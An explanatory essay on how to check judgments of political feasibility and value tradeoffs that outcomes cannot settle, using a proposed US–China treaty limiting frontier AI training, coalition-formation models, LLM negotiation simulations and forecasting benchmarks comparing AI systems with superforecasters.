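# Checking judgments of political feasibility and value tradeoffs when no outcome can settle them

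## What do these judgments claim, and why might events never check them?

Governments and their advisers often have to judge whether an untried policy could succeed and whether its benefits would justify the sacrifices it requires. The first is a feasibility judgment, a claim about whether, or how probably, people could bring about a political result if they tried. The second is a value tradeoff, a judgment of how much of one valued thing is worth giving up for another, such as how much economic growth a country should forgo for a given gain in safety. Governments act on these judgments long before anyone can tell from events who was right, and sometimes no one ever can.

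A proposed treaty on artificial intelligence raises questions of both political feasibility and value. The feasibility claim is that the United States and China can conclude, by 2030, a binding treaty that limits the training of frontier AI models. Frontier models are the most capable of their day, and training is the computation through which a model learns from data. The value question is whether the treaty's benefits would justify its drawbacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), one of the existing drafts, was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research nonprofit. It proposes a coalition, led by the two countries, that would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research until development could proceed safely, while preserving access to current,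 safe applications.

Diplomacy has so far produced much less. After a summit in September 2026, the two governments agreed on a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*), but the meeting brought no major breakthroughs. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a further understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), but neither step limits training.

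Commentators disagree about how much further the United States and China could go. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, called a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but thought narrower cooperation might be possible. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argued that a workable pact could rest on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes instead of trust. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argued that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must therefore be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. These writers are partly answering different questions, since Campbell was predicting what will happen and Wagman was judging what would work if the two countries tried it.

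None of these judgments comes with ground truth, meaning a known right answer. An examiner marking arithmetic has ground truth at hand, and a weather forecaster has it by the next evening. Verification here means showing that a judgment is correct without relying on trust in whoever made it. (Arms-control specialists also use the word for checking that states keep their commitments, as in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). That kind of checking would be part of the treaty itself.) Without ground truth, people rely on substitute checks, such as the judge's track record, the agreement of other experts, or the reasoning offered in support.

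### What it means to call a treaty feasible

An action can be feasible even when it is very unlikely. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, discusses the philosopher David Estlund's example of dancing like a chicken in public. Almost anyone could do this in front of students or an employer, but hardly anyone would, so the probability is close to zero. Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood therefore proposed in 2007 that an action is feasible if the agent has a reasonable probability of succeeding if the agent tries. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, illustrates the idea with two policies. The Australian government is strongly disposed not to resettle refugees onshore, but would succeed if it tried, so the policy is feasible. Eradicating recreational drugs is infeasible, because the government would fail however hard it tried.

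Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, divided this conditional-probability account into two tests. Their binary test asks whether the action runs into a hard constraint, something impossible to overcome, such as a law of logic or of nature. Their scalar test asks how probable success is, given that the agent tries, in the face of soft constraints: obstacles that lower the odds without reducing them to zero. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, names economic, institutional and cultural obstacles as the most obvious examples, and puts the two versions into formulas:

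Binary: outcome O is feasible if and only if some agent has an available action A such that P(O | A) > 0.

Scalar: the feasibility of O = P(O | the best available action).

P(O | A) is the probability of the outcome given the action. The scalar formula uses the best action because a poor attempt is weak evidence of what an agent can achieve, just as looking at a window is a worse test of how easily it breaks than throwing a brick at it. A treaty on AI training violates no law of nature, so it passes the binary test, as do many proposals that no diplomat would seriously pursue. Lawford-Smith accepts this because a test that permanently rules out options should be weak, or it may discard very good outcomes too early. In practice, we then have to rely mostly on the scalar version.

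Some philosophers still want a cut-off. Chahboun defends one in *The reasonability threshold in feasibility as 'conditional probability'*, and says its main difficulty is that the probability people regard as reasonable seems to shift with the stakes. A jump from the fifth floor with a one-in-ten chance of survival may be reasonable if the building is on fire, but absurd if the aim is to catch the last bus. Chahboun thinks the threshold can survive this problem, but it could still confuse debate about the treaty. A person who believes that unrestricted AI threatens human survival may call a 10% chance of success "feasible", while someone who doesn't may call the same chance "infeasible". They would seem to disagree about diplomacy when they actually disagree about the danger of AI, a confusion they can avoid by stating the probability.

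Lawford-Smith treats an agent's own motivation differently from other people's. She assumes that the agent in question tries, mainly so as not to let agents "off the moral hook", since a person's unwillingness to do something doesn't prove that they have no duty to do it. But other people's motivation is one of the soft constraints. It is therefore highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave the country, but not very feasible for Australia to take them in as immigrants, because that depends on a decision by Kim that Australia has no reason to expect. By the same rule, Beijing's reluctance makes a treaty less feasible for Washington, and Washington's reluctance makes it less feasible for Beijing.

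The conditional account is harder to apply to the two governments together. Stemplowska points out that if everyone on Earth tried to touch their own nose next Tuesday, nearly all would succeed, so on this account it is highly feasible, more so than a football team carrying out a plan to score. That is implausible, because nobody has a way to get billions of people to try at once. Southwood raises a related worry that when a group is not itself an agent, each member may be able to do its part while the members remain unable to work together. Stemplowska's remedy is to add two conditions. There must be a conceivable incentive for each participant under which all would probably do their share, and the participants must be able to know what their share is without learning it from the offer of that incentive. Two people in separate rooms, each facing a thousand buttons and told to press the same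 one without communicating, fail the second condition. Washington and Beijing can at least talk, but "if they tried" has to mean more than that each would like a treaty. A serious attempt might be defined as both governments opening negotiations with authority to accept limits on their own developers.

Wiens (2012), in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, makes a more basic objection. People often call a proposal infeasible because those in charge lack the will to pursue it. Wiens quotes an economist who thought it politically more feasible to close loopholes in the US tax code than to raise taxes on millionaires. The obstacle to the tax rise is reluctance, and an analysis that starts by assuming an attempt leaves out that obstacle. Wiens is also not persuaded by the moral argument for assuming an attempt. Wiens thinks philosophers should establish what feasibility is before asking whether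 it limits anyone's duties.

Wiens's alternative works like a budget. A shopper with $100 can afford many baskets of goods but not every basket. A society likewise has a limited stock of money, technology, institutional capacity and political will, and can give up some of one to get more of another. A result is feasible if the society could reach a stock of resources sufficient to meet all of the result's demands at once. On this view, a government might be able to secure the votes, the inspectors or the trade concessions for an AI treaty, but not all three together.

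Lawford-Smith's rule already accommodates part of the objection, since it treats as a constraint the reluctance of everyone except the agent whose choice is at issue. An adviser who asks what an outside campaign could get Congress to pass may count Congress's reluctance in full. The rule leaves out only the agent's own unwillingness, and that omission conflicts with ordinary speech, as Wiens says. Stemplowska concedes that some people cannot bring themselves to try, and proposes counting a person as merely unwilling if some conceivable incentive would move them, even one that nobody could offer. By this test, someone who would approach a spider to save a child is able to approach spiders. The test is very permissive when applied to governments, because it is easy to describe an imaginary incentive large enough to get almost any state to negotiate.

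Wiens's account also has gaps. Southwood notes that it explains motivational resources in terms of people's capacity for motivation, which is close to the notion it was meant to explain. And if possibility within a budget were enough for feasibility, winning ten lotteries in a day would count as feasible.

In *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (2025), Carey questions whether these philosophers are analysing a single concept. Southwood argued in 2022 that feasibility judgments have one function, to pick out the options worth deliberating about. Carey replies that people also use them to allocate blame, to predict, and to compare a proposal with similar ones that have worked elsewhere. When allocating blame, we should consider the chance of success if people try, because laziness is no excuse. A campaigner deciding where to spend a limited budget also needs to know how likely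 the relevant people are to try. Carey gives the example of a group campaigning to abolish capital punishment that has good reason to think voters will respond to arguments about money but ignore arguments about human dignity. The group can blame voters for this but still has to plan around it. If Carey is right, much of the dispute between Wiens and defenders of the conditional account disappears, but we would have to say each time which question a feasibility judgment is meant to answer.

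### The numbers behind the treaty

That price is worth paying, because the possible answers lie far apart. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a serious attempt by both governments before 2030 is 10%, that the chance of success given such an attempt is 40%, and that no treaty can come about without one. Then

P(treaty) = P(attempt) × P(treaty | attempt) = 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04.

Out of a hundred equally likely futures, the governments try and succeed in four, try and fail in six, and never try in ninety. The treaty's chance is 4% overall and 40% if both governments try, so one analyst can call it a long shot and another can call it achievable while they agree on every figure. A US president weighing whether to start talks needs a third number, the chance of a treaty if Washington tries. If the 10% chance that both governments try combines a 30% chance that Washington makes a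 serious effort with a one-in-three chance that Beijing responds in kind, the president's number is one third of 40%, or about 13%.

The 40% goes untested in nine cases out of ten. Even the absence of a treaty in 2030 would barely count against the optimists. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both accept the 10% chance of an attempt, but the optimist puts success given an attempt at 80% and the pessimist puts it at 10%. Their overall forecasts of a treaty are then 8% and 1%, which means they gave 92% and 99% to there being no treaty. An observer who found the two equally credible beforehand, and who learns only that no treaty has appeared, should now favour the pessimist by about 52 to 48. If the observer also learns that nobody tried, this small shift disappears, because both forecasters gave that the same probability.

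Forecasting platforms have the same problem with conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. Metaculus, a website where people give probabilities for future events, once asked about a US–China AI treaty under two conditions. Eleven forecasters gave 1% if the United States banned TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, or forced its sale, and 5% if it did not. The first condition came true and no treaty followed, so the 1% forecast could be checked against an outcome. Metaculus annulled the 5% forecast, which no event can ever test. In a second pair, forecasters estimated when AI would become capable of developing AI software, with and without US restrictions on computing power before 2026. No restrictions came, so Metaculus annulled the forecast that assumed them, the one a policymaker considering restrictions would have wanted tested.

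A forecast without conditions avoids annulment by combining the chance that anyone tries with the chance that an attempt succeeds. In Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), forecasters gave a 19% chance that both countries would sign a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030, and 40% by 2040. That question is broader than the treaty considered here, since monitoring alone would satisfy it. It will get an answer, but a reader of the 19% cannot tell whether the forecasters expect no one to try or expect attempts to fail, and the two call for different policies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a project closer to a feasibility judgment, in which professional forecasters estimate how likely possible US–China measures to build confidence between the two nuclear powers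 are to succeed.

### Other ways an answer can go missing

Even a serious attempt would settle less than it seems to, because it happens only once. If negotiators succeed, the result favors a person who had said 60% over one who had said 40%, but it shifts the odds between them only by a factor of 1.5. The success rate over repeated attempts would gradually separate them. It would take about two dozen independent attempts, all with the same underlying chance of success, for the gap of 20 percentage points between their estimates to reach twice the typical sampling error. There have not been two dozen attempts by these two governments to limit this technology in similar circumstances.

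Outcomes may also come too late. A government deciding in 2026 whether to push for a treaty needs the judgment then, and the outcome in 2030 can only help with later decisions. Lawford-Smith holds that an action has to bring about a result in a more or less stable way, so the question is whether an arrangement could last for a given time. If two governments signed a treaty in 2029 and abandoned it in 2033, people would still be disputing well after the deadline whether a lasting treaty had been achievable by 2030.

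A judgment can also affect the outcome it describes. If officials hear that a treaty is hopeless and decide not to attempt it, the lack of a treaty appears to confirm the judgment, but there is no treaty partly because of the judgment itself.

The question of worth differs from all of these because it may have no right answer. Scher and colleagues defend a halt by pointing to catastrophic risks, including human extinction from AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. But a halt would also postpone medical, scientific and economic gains. Part of the disagreement is about how large the risk is, how much a treaty would reduce it, and how long it would delay progress. These facts are hard to establish because people who live under a treaty never observe the same years without one. Even if everyone agreed on the facts, for example that the treaty would cut the chance of catastrophe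 by two percentage points and delay new medicines by five years, someone would still have to decide whether the tradeoff was a good one. Philosophers dispute whether such a question has a right answer, and even if it does, no later event will show what it is.

### Scoring the answers that do arrive

Forecasters have well-tested ways of scoring forecasts on resolvable questions, meaning questions about the future that a later, observable event will answer. "Will both governments have signed a treaty capping the computing power used in AI training before January 1, 2030?" is resolvable once someone has defined what counts as a cap, but "Could they have signed one?" is not. Substitute checks for unresolvable questions try to match the standard set by these scoring methods.

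The most common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives the treaty a 4% chance scores (0.04 − 0)² = 0.0016 if there is no treaty and (0.04 − 1)² = 0.9216 if there is one. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

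Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 40% chance, reporting 40% gives an expected score of 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. Exaggerating to 60% gives 0.4 × 0.4² + 0.6 × 0.6² = 0.28, which is worse, and every other departure from 40% also raises the expected score. But the score barely separates people on a question like the treaty. If no treaty came, the optimist and the pessimist from the earlier calculation, with overall forecasts of 8% and 1%, would score 0.0064 and 0.0001. Their scores would differ by less than one hundredth of a point, even though their estimates of what a serious attempt would achieve differ by a factor of eight.

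Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 40% to each of twenty events and eight of them occur, the forecasts at that level are well calibrated. If fifteen occur, the forecasts were far too low. Good calibration does not require much insight. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. A colleague who correctly gives half the days a 10% chance of rain and the other half 50% is equally well calibrated but has a better (lower) average score of 0.17. Forecasting tournaments use the Brier score partly because it measures this ability to tell days apart as well as calibration.

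Calibration is also a property of many forecasts taken together. A single estimate that the treaty has a 40% chance if the governments try is neither well nor badly calibrated, whatever happens in the negotiations. The forecaster may have a record on other questions, but that record covers only questions that events could settle.

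## Which parts of a feasibility judgment can be checked after all?

Parliamentary elections regularly raise questions similar to the one about the treaty, but these are soon answered. When no party wins a majority, several usually have to agree on a coalition, and people can predict which one will form. After Germany's election in September 2017, the Christian Democrats, the Free Democrats and the Greens negotiated until the Free Democrats walked out in November. In March 2018 the Christian Democrats took office with the Social Democrats instead. A forecaster who had given a probability to a coalition of the first three parties could calculate a Brier score within six months of the election. It is still a matter of opinion whether those parties could have formed a government if the Free Democrats had kept negotiating.

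Outcomes can settle only some parts of a feasibility judgment about a treaty, so it helps to know how well people judge those parts. De Marchi and Laver (2023) argue in *The Governance Cycle in Parliamentary Democracies* that the make-up of new governments is an almost ideal test for a theory of bargaining, because it matters, anyone can observe it, and every election adds a case.

### Ranking every possible government

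Martin and Stevenson, in *The Conditional Impact of Incumbency on Government Formation*, start by listing every combination of parties that could govern. Each party is either in or out, and at least one must be in, so a parliament with p parties has 2^p − 1 possible governments, which is 255 for eight parties and 2,047 for eleven. Fortunato, Lee and Stevenson, in *Can (and do) Voters Use Simple Mental Models to Forecast Cabinet Composition?*, note that the number routinely runs into the thousands. They also summarize the features that best predict which combination will govern. It tends to include the largest party and the party in the middle of the left–right order, to have members close in ideology, and to hold a majority that it would lose if any member left.

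Researchers combine such features into a score for each candidate, with a weight for each feature, and turn the scores into probabilities with a formula called the conditional logit model:

P(i) = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

Here sᵢ is the score of candidate i and n is the number of candidates. The exponential function makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. The researchers choose the weights that give the highest probability to the governments that formed.

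Kayser, Orlowski and Rehmert (2021), in *Coalition Inclusion Probabilities*, estimated weights from 262 rounds of government formation in 20 countries. Their simplest model scores each possible coalition on three features. A coalition gains 1.58 points if it includes the largest party and 3.09 if it is the outgoing coalition, and it loses 7.49 points times its ideological range, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a hypothetical parliament with only three possible coalitions, the outgoing one includes the largest party and has a range of 0.3, so it scores 1.58 + 3.09 − 2.25 = 2.42. A new coalition that includes the largest party and has a range of 0.2 scores 0.08. A third, without the largest party and with a range of 0.25, scores −1.87. The model converts these scores into probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. Without the points for incumbency, the second coalition would be the most likely at 62%, and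 the outgoing one would have 29%.

Kayser and colleagues then tried several models on 62 rounds set aside at random, all from parliaments without a majority party. They counted a hit when the top-ranked candidate was the government that formed. Their fullest model had 30 hits (48%) and the three-feature model had 28 (45%). Martin and Stevenson's models of 2001 and 2010, with weights estimated from the same data, had 27 and 25. A lead of two or three hits in 62 could easily be luck, so the extra variables added little measurable accuracy.

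All four models easily beat chance. The 62 rounds had 18,100 candidate coalitions in total, of which 0.3% formed, although a blind guess does better in a small parliament (three parties can form only seven coalitions). Always guessing the sitting coalition is a harder baseline to beat. In Martin and Stevenson's earlier work, outgoing coalitions returned immediately about 35% of the time, so that guess would have been right in about a third of cases. Martin and Stevenson also cite a model by Hanna Bäck and Patrick Dumont that was right in 12% of its predictions without a term for incumbency and 32% with one. A first treaty has no incumbent, so judging its chances is closer to predicting coalitions without that term.

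Even incumbency is less informative than it looks. Martin and Stevenson found that a sitting coalition's advantage disappears if the partners have fallen out in public or lost seats. Part of the advantage also reflected lasting traits of particular parties, and controlling for these reduced it from nearly sevenfold odds to about two and a half times.

Counting correct predictions can show that a confident impression of a rule's accuracy is wrong. Robert Aumann, a game theorist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, said in a 1995 interview that one rule had predicted Israeli governments quite well since 1977. Under this rule, the party forming the government picks the majority coalition that gives it the most power, measured by how often its arrival would turn a losing group into a winning one. *Coalition Formation Theories Revisited* (Chua and Felsenthal, 2006) tested the rule on Israel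 and eight European countries, and the rule made fewer correct predictions than any of the rival theories. It was also vague, since after the 1996 Israeli election it allowed 246 of the 739 majority coalitions open to the leading party, so a third of the possible outcomes would have counted as correct. The same check can't be run on an expert who claims to judge well whether treaties that governments never attempted were feasible, because there are no outcomes to count.

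### The governments that never formed

A conditional logit model also gives a probability to each candidate government that did not form. Researchers can check the calibration of these probabilities over many elections, but that cannot settle whether another government could have formed in any single case. As de Marchi and Laver (2023) note in *Empirical Analyses of Government Formation and Stability*, where they test their own simulation of party bargaining, such a model yields a range of probable outcomes for each case, but only one occurs.

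The formula also makes the strong assumption that the odds between any two candidates stay the same whatever else is on offer. Suppose coalition A has a 60% chance of forming, B has 30% and C has 10%. If A becomes impossible, the model gives 75% to B and 25% to C. But if C is just A with one small party added, the politicians who wanted A would probably turn to C. Glasgow, Golder and Golder (2012), in *New Empirical Strategies for the Study of Parliamentary Government Formation*, showed that the usual test of this assumption was biased towards accepting it, and their improved test found clear violations. So a model can predict fairly well which coalition will form and still be wrong about what would have happened if that coalition had been impossible.

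These probabilities also differ from feasibility on the conditional account, which depends on whether people would succeed if they tried. When Kayser and colleagues re-estimated Martin and Stevenson's models, a public vow by one party not to govern with another cut a coalition's odds to about a tenth. Some of those coalitions might have worked well if the parties had tried. The model treats a refusal to try the same as a failed attempt, which is right for predicting governments. An adviser who wants to know what determined politicians could achieve would need to separate the two, but the list of governments that formed doesn't distinguish them.

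### Simulated negotiations

Researchers have also tried to simulate the bargaining itself with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. An early attempt, *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents* (Moghimifar, Li and colleagues, 2024), covered six European coalitions from 2011 to 2013. The researchers already knew which two parties had governed together in each country. The task was to predict, for every statement in the two manifestos, whether the final coalition agreement included it fully, partly or not at all. Two AI agents, one for each party, discussed a statement for up to three rounds, and each could support it, oppose it, reword it or offer a compromise.

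The researchers scored the predictions with macro F1, which averages the scores for the three categories so that rare categories count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 100, and random guessing would get around 30. With GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now far out of date, the agents scored between 36 and 53 depending on the party, with an average of 46.5. When the researchers skipped the negotiation and asked GPT-3.5 to classify each statement directly, the average was 45.7, so the simulated bargaining added almost nothing. The 46.5 may also be too high, because the feedback the agents received during the simulation included how well their results matched the true outcome. The labels treated as true came from another model, GPT-4, and no human checked them.

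Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *Digital Pantheon*, built a more elaborate simulation of the talks behind the 2019 government of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. They trained a separate version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on the manifesto of each of the three governing parties, so that it would argue as a partisan instead of drifting towards neutrality. Each agent could also look up passages in its manifesto. Another agent, based on the largest party's version, led the talks as broker. For each of 22 policy topics, it drafted an agreement over four rounds. The researchers ran the simulation three times and had another model, Qwen3.6, compare every provision with the real parties' agreement.

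On average, 9.9% of the provisions fully matched the real agreement, 35.9% partly matched it and 54.2% did not appear in it. Many partial matches had the right general commitment but added an invented figure or institution. Education had the highest share of full matches, at 23%, and the budget had one of the lowest, at 1%. Of the provisions that came directly from a manifesto, 13.9% matched fully, compared with 4.0% of those the agents made up during the talks, such as a target of 1.15% of national income for education.

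These figures are hard to interpret. The simulation started with the real coalition, so it did not test whether AI can predict who will govern. The 22 topics also came from the real agreement. Van Mulders and colleagues include no baseline that simply copies promises from the manifestos, although the 2024 results suggest that a method without bargaining might do about as well. Because the four-round procedure ends with a draft agreement and cannot break down, it provides little evidence about whether an agreement was achievable. Real parties can walk out, as the Free Democrats did in 2017.

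Gemma 3's training data may also have included the agreement. Google released the model in 2025, about six years after the Flemish parties published their agreement, and the researchers did not test for this. Suppose a simulation that captures bargaining would match the agreement this well 60% of the time, and one that relies on memorized text and manifestos would do so 50% of the time. Then the match should raise the odds that the simulation captures bargaining by a factor of only 1.2. Three runs add little evidence, because they only show how much the simulation's results vary on one case.

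Coalitions at least allow a better test. Researchers could choose an election held after the model's training data ends and publish a simulated coalition agreement before the real one appears. They could repeat this over several elections and include a manifesto-only baseline each time. Van Mulders and colleagues suggest simulating a coalition that never formed as future work, but there would be no real agreement to compare it with.

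### What earlier treaties can tell us

Coalition researchers have hundreds of cases, but their results still depend on which ones they include. Kayser and colleagues' fullest model was right in 48% of rounds without a majority party, and in 60% of all rounds when they added those with a majority party, which are easier to predict. Treaties provide far fewer cases, so the choice of comparison class (the past cases a forecaster uses to get a base rate) matters much more.

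Between 1972 and 2010, Washington and Moscow signed ten agreements that limited nuclear weapons, missile defenses or nuclear tests, not counting later protocols. Eight came into force and two (SALT II and START II) never did, so the base rate for a signed treaty taking effect is 80%. But the two agreements on nuclear testing took 14 and 16 years to come into force, and START I took more than three. Only five of the ten took effect within three years of signature, which is roughly the time left before 2030, so the base rate for that period is 50%.

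Both figures cover only what happens after a treaty is signed, while most of the doubt about an AI treaty concerns what happens before. In 1977 and 1978 the Carter administration opened talks with Moscow on a complete nuclear test ban, military forces in the Indian Ocean, anti-satellite weapons and conventional arms sales. None of these talks produced a treaty. A general success rate for negotiations is hard to compile, because states register treaties with the United Nations once they are in force, while talks that collapse leave no comparable record. A forecaster who works from treaty collections will therefore overestimate how often negotiations succeed.

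The United States and China have never concluded a bilateral arms-control treaty, so the closest comparison class has no cases. Both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it, while more than 170 other states have. A forecaster who calculates the share of signatures that led to ratification therefore gets a rate above 90%, while one who counts whole treaties records this one as a failure, because it cannot enter into force until both countries ratify it.

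None of these classes fits well. The nuclear agreements involved similar rivalry and inspection problems, but they limited weapons that governments owned, while private companies train most frontier AI models and sell access to them. Forecasters could defend very different starting estimates, and the outcome of one treaty would not show which class was right. It seems best to state the class along with the estimate, so others can see where a disagreement comes from.

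### Splitting the treaty into questions that resolve

A forecaster who divides the treaty into steps can use a different comparison class for each one and can be proved wrong at more points. The probabilities below are again only illustrative.

| Question, to resolve before 2030 | Chance if the previous answer is yes | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Do both governments open talks on limiting AI training, with authority to accept limits on their own developers? | 10% | 10% |
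| Does either side table a treaty text? | 80% | 8% |
| Do both accept inspection of their large data centers? | 70% | 5.6% |
| Do both ratify the treaty? | 70% | 3.9% |

The whole calculation is

P(treaty) = 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 0.039.

The probabilities of the last three steps multiply to 39%, so the result stays close to the earlier figures of 40% for success given an attempt and 4% overall. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Ratification looks very unlikely today, but governments that had already accepted inspectors would be far more willing to ratify. The number of steps can also distort the answer, since nine steps at 90% each multiply to 39%, and a forecaster who finds each step "very likely" may be surprised by the product. The chain may also miss other routes to a treaty, such as both countries first adopting limits at home and writing them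 into a treaty later.

The US–China contacts of 2026 show how much the wording of the first question matters. "Will the two governments hold talks on AI in 2026?" can be answered yes, since they agreed in September on a communication channel for AI incidents. "Will they open talks on limiting AI training?" cannot yet be answered yes, because neither that channel nor the November understanding on military decisions concerns training. A forecaster who predicted the channel deserves credit, but the channel is weak evidence about the treaty, because governments that never intend to limit training would still want a way to warn each other about accidents. A question about the November understanding would have been hard to write. The public learned of it from the US Treasury secretary, so the question writer would have had to decide in advance whether an announcement by one government counts as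 an agreement.

If talks on training never open, the other three questions lapse and the 39% can't be checked. The steps still show where the optimist and the pessimist from the earlier calculation disagree. The pessimist might accept the figures for tabling a text and for ratification but give inspection only an 18% chance, which lowers the chance of success given an attempt to about 10%. They could then look for a related question that can be settled without treaty talks, such as whether either government will admit foreign inspectors to a single data center by 2028 under some smaller arrangement. If one did, that would support the optimist's view, though admitting inspectors to one data center is a much smaller concession than admitting them to all.

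Even if a treaty came about, it might not test the forecast a president needs. Suppose a serious AI accident leads both governments to open talks. The accident would also make them more willing to accept inspection and to ratify, so the 39% may mostly reflect talks that follow an accident. A president deciding whether to propose talks next month, with no accident, needs a causal forecast, which is the probability of an event if someone deliberately changes one thing and leaves all else as it was. That probability could be far lower than 39%, and a treaty signed after an accident would not show whether the causal forecast was right.

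## Does a good forecasting record carry over to questions that never resolve?

A president who cannot test a forecast about the treaty can still check how often the forecaster has been right before. People choose surgeons and fund managers by their track records, and this is probably the most familiar substitute for testing a judgment directly. It works only if skill at forecasting questions that resolve carries over to questions that never do.

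We can express the carry-over as a correlation, r, between forecasters' skill on resolvable questions and their skill on unresolvable ones. If a forecaster is one standard deviation better than average on resolvable questions, our best guess is that they are r standard deviations better than average on unresolvable ones. We could rank forecasters by their records alone if r were 1, and the records would be useless if r were 0. Nobody can calculate r directly for feasibility judgments, so the evidence has to come from similar cases, such as forecasts about the distant future and simulated worlds that researchers can rerun.

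### Human forecasters

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent Cold War analysts disagreed about how the conflict was going and what would happen next, which made it hard to judge their expertise. He therefore collected checkable political and economic predictions from a widening range of experts and waited for the outcomes, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock's resulting book, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), reported that the specialists were barely more accurate than chance. Many of them had excellent credentials, so credentials are a poor substitute for a forecasting record.

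Later tournaments were more encouraging. The US intelligence services funded a series of them from 2011, and Tetlock's team found that a small group of volunteers stayed far more accurate than the rest. Tetlock called them superforecasters, and he and Dan Gardner described their habits in *Superforecasting* (2015). So forecasting skill exists and a record can reveal it, but the organizers needed questions that events would soon settle.

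### AI forecasters

AI systems can build up the same kind of record much faster, since one system can answer thousands of questions. The best-known test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. Half of its questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from published series such as share prices and interest rates. The other half are market questions, which come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on events or forecast them. ForecastBench adjusts each forecaster's Brier score for the difficulty of the questions and converts the result, B, into an index:

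Index = 100 × (1 − √B)

A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always answers 50% gets 50, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. In October 2026 Harford reported scores of 68.9 for the superforecasters and 68.8 for the best specialized AI systems. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special preparation scored a little over 61.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. The Institute calculated a p-value of 0.41 for this system, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate,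 chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results do not prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate, and the Institute described them as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected eight days later in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, when superforecasters answered one set of questions, largely alone and with little updating. They normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in. The AI systems have kept improving and have answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment, which the Institute admits grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment also thought many of the questions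 were too easy to settle from databases. The Institute regards market questions as the better test of judgment, but its examples included whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

For questions that never resolve, Good Judgment's complaint about copying matters most. Forecasters on ForecastBench can see a recent market price for each market question, which is in effect the crowd's probability. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 resolved forecasts, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the prices shown to forecasters. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters had also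 seen the prices, so the complaint applies to people as well as machines.

Dominus also compared ForecastBench's own baseline models with and without the market price. Their median score on market questions was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the score for always answering 50%. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The leading systems have search tools that the baseline models lack, so they would probably do better without the price. But no market can take bets on whether an unattempted treaty was achievable, because it could never pay out. A forecaster whose record is partly due to market prices would have to answer such questions without them.

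The leading systems may rely on markets as well. According to Good Judgment, the *Financial Times* had an AI system forecast US interest-rate decisions going back to November 2024, and it did about as well as the market. According to its written reasoning for one meeting, it relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters have beaten the market on these decisions, for example by still forecasting a 100% chance before the September 2025 cut, when the market was in the low 90s. One such correct call is weak evidence of skill, because the Brier scores for 100% and 92% differ by only 0.0064.

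Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by holding regular contests between AI bots and a current team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). In four seasons in 2024 and 2025, the professionals had led by 8.9 to 20 points. By spring 2026, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, their lead was down to 1.25 points, which was not significant either. Good Judgment cited the professionals' "large margin" in these contests in its July rebuttal, but neither 2026 result shows one. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer.

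*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that an AI system also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in 2026. The Institute promised new superforecaster predictions for the autumn. In October Harford wrote that it was still gathering human forecasts, and no results seem to have appeared by early December. The results could settle whether AI or human forecasters are slightly ahead, but a clear AI win would only extend the record on questions that resolve fairly soon. Metaculus's spring contest, for example, had 297 questions about events due between January and May of the same year.

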